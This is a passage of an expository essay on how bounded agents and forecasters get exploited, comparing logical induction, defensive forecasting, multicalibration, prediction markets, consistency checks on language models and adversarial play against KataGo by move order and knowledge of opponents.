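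Some repairs also fail. If one in five does, an agent that tries to fix all million inconsistencies still leaves 200,000 exposed to an exploiter that inspects everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a similar problem in missile defence. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, and the attacker launches ten times as many missiles and the defender ten times as many interceptors, then ten times as many missiles get through.

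Repairs can also create new opportunities for exploitation. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market whose repeating pattern of returns has two similar halves. The same run of returns precedes a rise in the first half and a fall in the second, so even a trader with a long memory can't predict what follows it. A trader with a short memory can profit only in the first half, and its trades slightly shrink one of the returns there. This lets the long-memory trader tell the halves apart, which doubles its gain per repetition from 2 to 4. If the long-memory trader had traded first, it would have shrunk the returns in both halves equally, and its later gain would have stayed at 2.

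### Moving first, knowing the opponent and paying for errors

The toy model leaves out the order of play and what each side knows about the other. The cases in earlier sections differ in both, and in what happens when someone finds an error.

| Case | Who commits first | What one side can learn about the other | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Traders | The agent simulates the traders | Lost money |
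| Bounded inductive agents | Hypotheses | The agent runs the hypotheses | Lost reward |
| Defensive forecasting | Gambler | The forecaster evaluates the gambler's plan | Lost money |
| Forecast tests | Forecaster | The forecaster may know the test | A failed test |
| Multicalibration | Whoever chooses the tests | The algorithm runs the tests while building the predictor | A detected difference |
| Prediction markets | Traders who post offers | The exploiter sees their prices | Lost money |
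| Checks on language models | The model | The checker asks related questions | A detected inconsistency |
| Go | KataGo | The exploiter practises against KataGo | Lost games |

An agent that commits last and can run its opponents' programs may not need a growing advantage in compute. In defensive forecasting, the forecaster runs the gambler's program about 20 times. If the program takes twice as long, so do those runs, and the ratio of the two sides' compute stays the same. Multicalibrated predictors can likewise grow in proportion to the tests, as long as the tests can't query the predictor on other cases.

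An agent that commits first and then stays the same is in a worse position. Someone who posts an offer on a prediction market relies partly on fees and delays for protection, but KataGo had no such protection while its opponents practised against it. An agent that responds quickly also gives exploiters less time. Hasanhodzic and colleagues note that some investors update popular trading strategies only once a month, and a faster strategy can exploit them between updates.

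An agent that has its opponent's program may still not know what the opponent will do, because the program may take too long to run. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how logical induction could help by letting the agent assign a probability to a claim such as "the opponent will cooperate" before it has a proof either way. But an opponent with more compute may still predict the agent better than the agent can predict it.

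The most demanding requirements come from tests that only detect errors, such as the factoring test, which is far easier to run than to pass. Failing such a test harms a forecaster only if someone acts on the result. If an employer dismisses forecasters who fail, for example, the test matters as much as a gambler betting against them would.

People can also know about an error for years without being able to profit from it. Yudkowsky points out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive many investors already considered a bad choice. The investors could trade the shares, but they couldn't make money by correcting the company's decision. In such cases, giving investors more compute would help them find more mistakes without putting more pressure on the company to fix them.
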